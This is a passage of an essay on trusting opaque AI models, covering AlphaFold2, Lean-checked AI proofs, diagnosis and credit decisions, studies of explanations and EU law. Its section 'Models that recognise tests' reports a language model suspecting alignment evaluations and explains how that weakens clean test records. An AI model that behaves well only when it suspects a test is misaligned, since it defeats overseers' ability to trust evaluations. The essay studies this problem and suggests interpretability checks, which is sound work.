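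So there is someone to trust, the person who tested the model. This answers Koskinen well where a test can settle whether the model is right, but it answers her point about values less well, because a test can show how many false alarms and missed tumours the model produces but not how many of each are acceptable. Someone has to decide that and take responsibility for the decision, though they need not understand the model's weights.

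AlphaFold2 also shows that scientists use opaque models beyond the context of discovery. Zakharova (2024) observes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that they mostly take its predictions at face value and use them for further modelling, for example in the search for drugs, where experiments come much later. Scientists test few of the predictions individually, and those who build on them rely on the model's general record.

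### A proof that a computer has checked

People do not need a record for some outputs. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the many-sided shapes that represent the possible solutions to some planning problems. A common way to find the best solution is to walk along the shape's edges from corner to corner, so mathematicians wanted to know how long the walk might have to be.

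A cube has 6 faces and 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are 6 − 3 = 3 edges apart. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough to connect any two corners of a shape with n faces in d dimensions. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs 5% more. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, would always be enough, and disagreed about the likely answer. The answer is no, as Kalai (2026) announces in the title of *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

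A computer program called Lean checked the proof. Lean takes a theorem and its proof, written in a formal language, and verifies that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or an error-prone network wrote the proof. A model that was wrong 99 times out of 100 would still be useful for finding proofs, because Lean would reject the 99 wrong ones.

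People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If they get a definition wrong, Lean may verify a flawless proof of a different theorem. The accompanying paper may also not match the code. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the one in the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem. Readers can rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but if they read the paper to find out why, they may be studying a different argument.

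But outsiders cannot always see the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, exists in the mathematical sense. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it. Until OpenAI releases it, everyone else has to trust the committee, much as Ortmann's scientists trust the people who tested AlphaFold2.

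### No checker for a diagnosis or a loan

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) sets two conditions for scientists to be in control of a tool. *Tracking* means that what the tool does conforms to the standards of the field, and *tracing* means that someone in the field can follow how it gets its results. A checked proof meets the standards of mathematics even if nobody can trace how the AI found it. In medicine, it is much harder to establish tracking without tracing, because no program can certify a single diagnosis as correct. Tests on many pictures can also mislead, since a network that detects rulers instead of dangerous moles will look accurate as long as the test pictures contain rulers too.

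A doctor can often order a biopsy, which comes closest to checking the network's answer, but she uses the network partly to decide who needs one. If the network wrongly clears a patient, the doctor may not find out for years. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that when so much is at stake, opacity undermines a doctor's ability to gain knowledge from even a very reliable system.

The bank is in a worse position because it can learn only from the loans it makes. In the earlier example, the toy network refused all 200 applicants from the listed postcodes and 80 others, out of 1,000. Suppose that 95% of the remaining 720 repay. That record is impressive, but it contains nothing about the 280 people the bank turned away. It would be the same even if all 200 applicants from the listed postcodes would have repaid. The bank could find out whether they would repay by lending to a few of them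 at random, but this would cost money if the network was right.

Even if the model is right that people in her postcode miss more payments, an applicant may also object to being judged by her neighbours' behaviour. Doboszewski and Elder's position allows for this kind of objection. They recommend opaque methods for astronomy, where a biased result is unlikely to harm anyone seriously. In criminal justice they see good reasons to prefer interpretable models, because opacity makes it hard to tell whether a decision is fair and people may have a right to know the reasons for it.

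### Models that recognise tests

Reliabilists assume that a model behaves in use as it did in testing. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars had passed every time, but the results were almost no guide to their emissions on the road.

Language models can also recognise tests, without being programmed to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a decline in several properties that allow people to oversee models. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

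A clean test record can be much weaker evidence if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. A model that misbehaved in 0.3% of cases would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without a failure, so a clean result lets us say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. Now suppose that the model suspects a test in 960 of the 1,000 cases. Only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 40 clean results rule out only rates above about 7% at the same confidence level.

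This is the worst case, since a model that suspects a test may not act differently. Researchers cannot tell from its record whether it does, because it would pass either way, but they might be able to tell from evidence inside the model. If they can find the features that represent "this is a test", they can suppress those features and see whether the behaviour changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for Texas. So for language models that act on their own, understanding part of the mechanism may be necessary to establish reliability at all. The problem hardly arises for AlphaFold2, which has no occasion to act differently when tested.

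### Opaque compared with what?

Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether people who demand transparency from algorithms are applying a double standard, since human decisions are opaque too and we generally accept the reasons people give for them. Søgaard points out that a doctor may be unaware of a bias that affects her diagnoses. She might take women's chest pain less seriously than men's, yet sincerely cite the test results when asked about a particular patient.

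In one respect, the network is easier to examine than the doctor. An investigator can give the network the same case twice, changing only the patient's sex, and compare the answers, as the bank's examiner did with addresses. The doctor would remember the first patient. People and language models can both explain their own behaviour wrongly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had carried the 1, but researchers could check the model's explanation against what had happened inside it.

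The usual reply to the charge of a double standard is that people can be held to account. A doctor can lose her licence, feel ashamed and change how she works, which gives her a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. Koskinen's notion of trust depends on this difference. No one can hold a network responsible in the same way, but the hospital that bought it and the company that trained it can answer for what they did, unless they are allowed to use its opacity as an excuse. Ananny and Crawford's advice to look across a system is useful because it directs attention to the hospital and the company.

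Scale is a better reason for treating networks differently from doctors. A biased doctor harms her own patients, and a colleague may not share her bias. If a thousand hospitals use the same network, they all make the same mistake, and a second opinion from another of these hospitals won't catch it. It seems reasonable to ask for more evidence about such a network than about a single doctor, but not for a kind of insight that nobody has into doctors either.

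### Whether explanations help people rely on models

To make opaque models safer, explanations should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, rather than aim to increase trust. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* notes that people misuse a system when they trust it too much and ignore it when they trust it too little.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 American clinicians. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw only an AI model's predictions, while others also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had mattered. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The changes in percentage points were:

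| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models relied on irrelevant or misleading cues. One, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have revealed the bias. But providing the explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

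*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found more benefit from explanations. In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made them less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check. Explanations that took as much effort to check as the maze took to solve helped little.

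Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, went further and showed some people the whole model. Across their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices using a simple formula with either two features or eight. Only some participants could see the formula's weights. Those who saw the weights of a two-feature formula were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following it when it was right. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing when the formula had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information.

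These results fit what we know about proofs. A checked proof is trustworthy because checking it is much easier than finding it, and the maze explanations helped for the same reason. A highlighted X-ray shows a clinician which areas the network relied on, but she still has to work out whether the diagnosis is right. She could learn more from an explanation she could verify, such as "the diagnosis would change if the patient were 79".

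### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not ban opaque models or require anyone to understand their weights. It requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy and known limitations. Whoever oversees the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice problems and override it. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

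If an organisation uses the output of one of these listed systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, the Act also gives that person the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that made the decision has to provide it, so a refused applicant would ask the bank, even if another company had trained the network.

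She may not have to rely on the AI Act, because European data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a company must explain which of the person's data it used and how, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might meet this duty by saying how far different data would have changed the result. The applicant to the toy bank would then learn that she would have got the loan at another address, and that no increase in her income would have helped.
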